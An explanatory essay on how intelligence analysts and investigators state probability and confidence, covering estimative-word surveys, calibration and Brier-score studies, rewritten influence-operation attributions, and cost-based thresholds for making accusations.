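In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the general who wrote the report expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy read it as favourable, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed within days.

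The CIA had some evidence on the problem by 1964, when Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported on a questionnaire answered by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The questionnaire asked for a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Wark found a consensus on 16 of them, meaning that at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Share of analysts within 10 points |
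|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Apparently | 70% | 58% |
| Suggests | 60% | 58% |
| We believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | Split, around 60% | 49% |

Policy officers tended to take the stronger phrases to mean lower probabilities than analysts did. "Highly likely" most often meant 90% to analysts and 80% to policy officers, so a warning seemed less certain to the officers who had to act on it. Wark ran the survey informally and couldn't rule out that colleagues had compared answers, which would make them appear to agree more than they did.

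Later experiments found more disagreement, even about the good words. In a 1982 study that Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) cite in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, readers took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. In a 24-country study led by David Budescu, members of the public took the probability words in climate reports to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists intended. They interpreted the words more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to them, which is a good reason to write "likely (about 70%)".

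Reports on influence operations often use the expressions that did badly in Wark's survey, such as "suggests", "apparently" and "we believe". They also use phrases that aren't on any scale, such as "linked to" and "consistent with". OpenAI, for example, found "Stop News" consistent with the work of a marketing company. That is useful, but the evidence could also be consistent with several other explanations, so the phrase doesn't give a probability.

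### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely a judgment is to be true, while a confidence level rates the basis for it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can say so with high confidence because nothing we could learn before the toss would change the figure. Now suppose a reader who hasn't seen a network's bank records gives a 60% chance that it works for a state. The reader should have low confidence in that figure, because the records might raise it to 95% or lower it to 10%.

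ODNI lets analysts base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that Russia probably did it" breaks this rule, and a reader can't tell whether "high" strengthens "probably" or describes the sources. An analyst could instead write, "Russia probably did it. We have high confidence in this judgment because we have the payroll records."

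The rule has not cleared up the confusion. In June 2024 ODNI released a National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019, which found that ICD 203 had never defined confidence levels. All the agencies gave the most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate", which makes the word nearly useless. The paper discussed improving the guidance, rebuilding the concept, replacing it or leaving it alone.

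The university's researchers also pointed out that probability and confidence can't be completely separate, since the same evidence feeds both. In their example, which uses two invented countries, an analyst could reasonably say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but not "Sylvania almost certainly will invade" with low confidence, because a poor basis can't justify being almost certain. Low confidence mostly goes with probabilities close to what the reader would have believed anyway.

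Analysts often state their confidence in a judgment instead of its probability. Friedman and colleagues note that the 2017 assessment of Russian interference included the official scale of probability phrases, but its key judgments used only confidence levels. Readers could see that the NSA was less confident than the other agencies that Putin wanted to help Trump, but not whether it thought this was 55% or 85% likely.

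### One scale for two things

Smith and colleagues, in their report of January 2026, put probability words, confidence levels and the Admiralty code side by side on a single scale from 0 to 100. They took the idea from STIX, a format for exchanging data on cyber threats, which gives each scale a numerical score so that computers can handle them together. This is convenient for a database, but it would mislead a reader who used it to interpret a sentence:

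- "Even chance" shares a row with "moderate confidence", at 40–59. A reader would take the NSA's moderate confidence in 2017 to mean that the agency thought the judgment a coin toss.
- "Almost certainly not true" shares a row with "very low confidence", at 0–19. An analyst who has almost no information would seem to be denying the claim.
- The same row includes the Admiralty rating "cannot be judged". A new source whom nobody has had time to check would look like a liar.
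- "Likely" shares a row with "high confidence", at 60–79. But when Smith and colleagues rate their own case about corruption stories, "high" means at least 80%.

The change in the meaning of "high" matters most. A reader who applied Smith and colleagues' table to their conclusion would think it had up to a 40% chance of being wrong, when they meant at most 20%. They write that the choice of scale matters less than defining each grade. They also recommend that every major claim in a public attribution come with a confidence range, the types of evidence behind it and the main gaps in that evidence. This is good advice if the author gives the probability separately.

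### Scoring a probability

A single judgment can't show whether an analyst's probabilities are any good, because things that are 80% likely fail to happen a fifth of the time. Researchers look at calibration and discrimination over many judgments. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. For a well-calibrated analyst, about 80% of the claims they call 80% likely turn out to be true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

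The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the claim is true and (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64, if it is false. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true. One analyst gives every claim a 60% probability. She is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help separate the true claims from the false ones, and her average Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). A second analyst gives 90% to 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are true. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.15 because his estimates do help separate true claims from false ones.

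Exaggerating also worsens the score. An analyst who says she is 80% sure and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16. If she says 95% to sound more authoritative, her average rises to about 0.18, because each miss now scores 0.90 instead of 0.64.

### What the calibration studies found

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts determined what had happened. About 94% of the forecasts gave a probability above 50% to events that happened or below 50% to events that didn't. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened.

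The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 points on average, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. Judging by their record, a forecast of 75% was best read as about 90%, and one of 25% as about 10%. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The main analysis left out many forecasts because their wording was too vague to convert to a number or because it was unclear whether the event had happened. When Mandel and Barnes added each group back in turn, using middling values, the score rose only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

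*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews roughly a decade of this Canadian research. It reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, and so don't know how accurate they are or which biases they have. Mandel writes in Policy Options that Barnes was already checking forecasts against events when the two met, and that such checks are rare partly because they take so much time. A unit whose staff want to know their own record may well be more accurate than average, so the Canadian results probably overstate how accurate intelligence forecasts are in general.

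American reports are harder to score because they rarely give numerical probabilities. For *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) had several people read each report and write down the probability they thought each forecast implied. Other people, who had not seen the report, judged whether the event had happened. In ten documents, readers gave about 80% to 34 forecasts, and 28 of those came true. The 2012 paper extended this to 14 documents and 187 forecasts, with an average gap of 11 points between the implied probabilities and the outcomes.

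Only two of those 14 documents were US National Intelligence Estimates, and the others came from the private companies Stratfor and Jane's. The documents were also much worse at discrimination, or telling apart events that would and wouldn't happen, than at calibration. In the estimate on Iraq's stability, readers inferred an average probability of 62% for events that happened and 58% for events that didn't. Lehner and colleagues argue that this is partly unavoidable, because such reports leave out easy predictions and concentrate on things that will probably happen.

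*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used the same approach on 99 forecasts from 41 classified reports, each the consensus of several agencies. The classified prediction market beat these reports by an average of 11 points. Reading the reports didn't make experienced analysts' own forecasts more accurate on average, so consensus reports may add less than their readers assume.

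Friedman and colleagues asked how much accuracy is lost when people replace numbers with words. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category. With three confidence levels, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 83%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher figures are worse. Superforecasters are the top 2% of participants.

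| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven phrases | 0.7% | 6% |
| Three confidence levels | 12% | 236% |
| Two categories, as with "we assess" | 31% | 562% |

The figures for superforecasters look alarming partly because their scores were so low to begin with, and the median losses were much smaller. Most people lost almost no accuracy by using the seven phrases. But the test assumes that every reader knows the official range and takes its midpoint, which readers in the other experiments failed to do. Accuracy fell much more with confidence levels, which is another reason not to use them in place of a probability.

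### Why this is weak evidence about attributions

All of these studies scored predictions, which come true or fail by a certain date, whereas attributions are seldom settled. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgments but left about 980 unscored because those explained past or current events instead of predicting new ones. The unscored judgments are the ones most like attributions.

Friedman and colleagues expect the future to be harder to judge than the present, which would make their results apply even more strongly to attributions, but they admit they have no data on this. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because people who never find out whether they were right have little chance to improve. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day, are very well calibrated. Attribution is more like medical diagnosis, where the answer exists but is hidden. Lehner and colleagues cite a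 1981 study in which doctors who were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia were right about 18% of the time, although other medical studies found smaller errors.

Suppose 80% of teams with well-calibrated attributions would forecast well, and 60% of teams with poorly calibrated ones would too. Learning that a team forecasts well would then raise the probability that its attributions are well calibrated from 50% to only 57%.

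Attributions could still be scored if investigators wrote down a probability for each link of a claim when they published it, then waited for leaks, indictments or confessions. Independent raters who hadn't seen the original figures would then judge each link, as in Lehner's method. The raters can give probabilities too, which addresses analysts' frequent objection that the truth is never certain. Raters in the 2012 study agreed with each other only 79% of the time, but correcting for their mistakes barely changed the results.

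In 2021 Germany blamed the Ghostwriter campaign on Russian military intelligence. Suppose readers took this to mean 90% confidence, and raters now see a 20% chance that Russia, rather than Belarus, ran the campaign. Germany's expected Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81, or 0.65. If it had said 60%, its expected score would be 0.32, which is still poor but about half as high.

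Measuring how often a source is right is difficult for two reasons. First, few cases are settled. A source that is right 80% of the time could easily get anything from 16 to 24 out of 25 right, so 25 cases couldn't distinguish it from one that is right 90% of the time. Second, settled cases are unrepresentative, because a leaked contract can prove that a state paid for a network, but hardly any document could prove that no state did. Tests with known answers would avoid both problems. A platform's staff could build fake networks and see whether investigators identified who ran them, or give investigators data from solved cases with the names removed.

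Investigators could also turn an attribution into predictions. A team that blames a contractor could state the probability that another organisation with its own data will name the same contractor within a year. This would test how well the team predicts what others will find, which is close to testing whether the attribution is true only if the others don't copy it.

### Three claims, rewritten

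Smith and colleagues "assessed with high confidence" that the campaign of Ukrainian corruption stories was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia. A clearer version would separate the network from the state:

> Someone very likely (about 90%) coordinated many of the Telegram channels and comment accounts that spread these stories in late 2023. The Russian state likely (about 70%) supported that work in some way. We have high confidence in the first judgment, because channels posted identical texts within minutes of each other and commenters used templates from one source. We have low confidence in the second, because we have no contracts or payment records and we selected the stories partly for their match with Kremlin messaging.

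The title of OpenAI's June 2026 announcement was "PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US". For the accounts that posted about data centres, it could have written:

> The users were almost certainly in China (about 95%). They likely worked for a private firm with government clients (about 75%). We have high confidence in the location because we can see how the users connected and what they typed, and moderate confidence about the clients because that judgment depends on the users' own work reports. We have seen no contract, we don't know who ordered these posts, and we found no sign that the posts spread far.

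The title "Firm in China likely behind fake posts on US data centres" is as short as the original and much harder to misread.

Citizen Lab's conclusion about PRISONBREAK was already hedged, but it had no numbers and did not consider a private group in its matrix:

> An Israeli agency or its contractor likely ran the 53 accounts (about 80%). The main alternative is a private group with no state client (about 15%). We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which depends mainly on the timing of a fake video during the strike on Evin Prison. X has not given us login data. Logins from Israel would make us more certain, and an email domain belonging to an exile group would make us much less certain.

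The last sentence of this version follows ODNI's advice to tell readers what new information would change the judgment. Such a sentence is often the most useful to a journalist or rival investigator, because it shows where to look next.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 75% is enough depends on what somebody wants to do with it. Let F be the cost of a false accusation and S the cost of wrongly staying silent. If the claim has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected cost of p × S. Acting is better when:

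p > F ÷ (F + S)

If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as a missed operation, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Only the ratio matters, so neither harm needs a dollar value. The ratios in the next table are illustrative.

| Action | What has to be true | F to S | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a platform to check some accounts | The accounts are fake | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Remove the accounts | The accounts are fake | 2 to 1 | 67% |
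| Name the country they came from | The operators were there | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Accuse a government | The operators worked for it | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Sanction a named person | That person took part for the state | 19 to 1 | 95% |

Each action depends on a different part of the claim. A platform can remove a fake network without knowing who runs it, and election officials can warn voters that a video is fabricated without mentioning Russia. By these figures, OpenAI had good grounds for naming China as the place of origin, but the think tank that changed this to "Beijing" did not have enough evidence to accuse the government. The same standard would rule out an unqualified accusation against Israel over PRISONBREAK. Saying "probably" lowers the threshold for an accusation, because a hedged statement does less damage if it is wrong.

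Smith and colleagues suggest a diplomatic protest when a state has shaped an operation, and sanctions or legal action when it has fully integrated the operation into its own work. Their proposal matches the response to how deeply the state was involved, but a government also needs to consider how probable the involvement is. A 60% chance that a ministry ran an operation directly may justify a weaker response than a 95% chance that it gave some informal help.

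Confidence affects whether to wait. Suppose the network discussed earlier has a 60% chance of working for a state, the threshold for an accusation is 80%, F is 4 and S is 1. The expected loss is 0.6 from staying silent and 1.6 from accusing the state. If investigators can first get the bank records, which will move the probability to either 95% or 10%, the expected loss falls to about 0.16. Waiting is worth it unless the delay itself causes a loss greater than this reduction, as it might in the last week of an election campaign. There is no reason to wait if further evidence is unlikely to turn up.

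Accusers usually weigh the consequences for themselves, which may differ from the consequences for the public. An unnamed official who would suffer little from a false accusation, and four times as much from staying silent about a real operation, will speak up whenever he is more than 20% sure. The analyst who has to sign the report may want to be 90% sure. If both make the same accusation, readers should therefore infer much less about the strength of the evidence from the official's.
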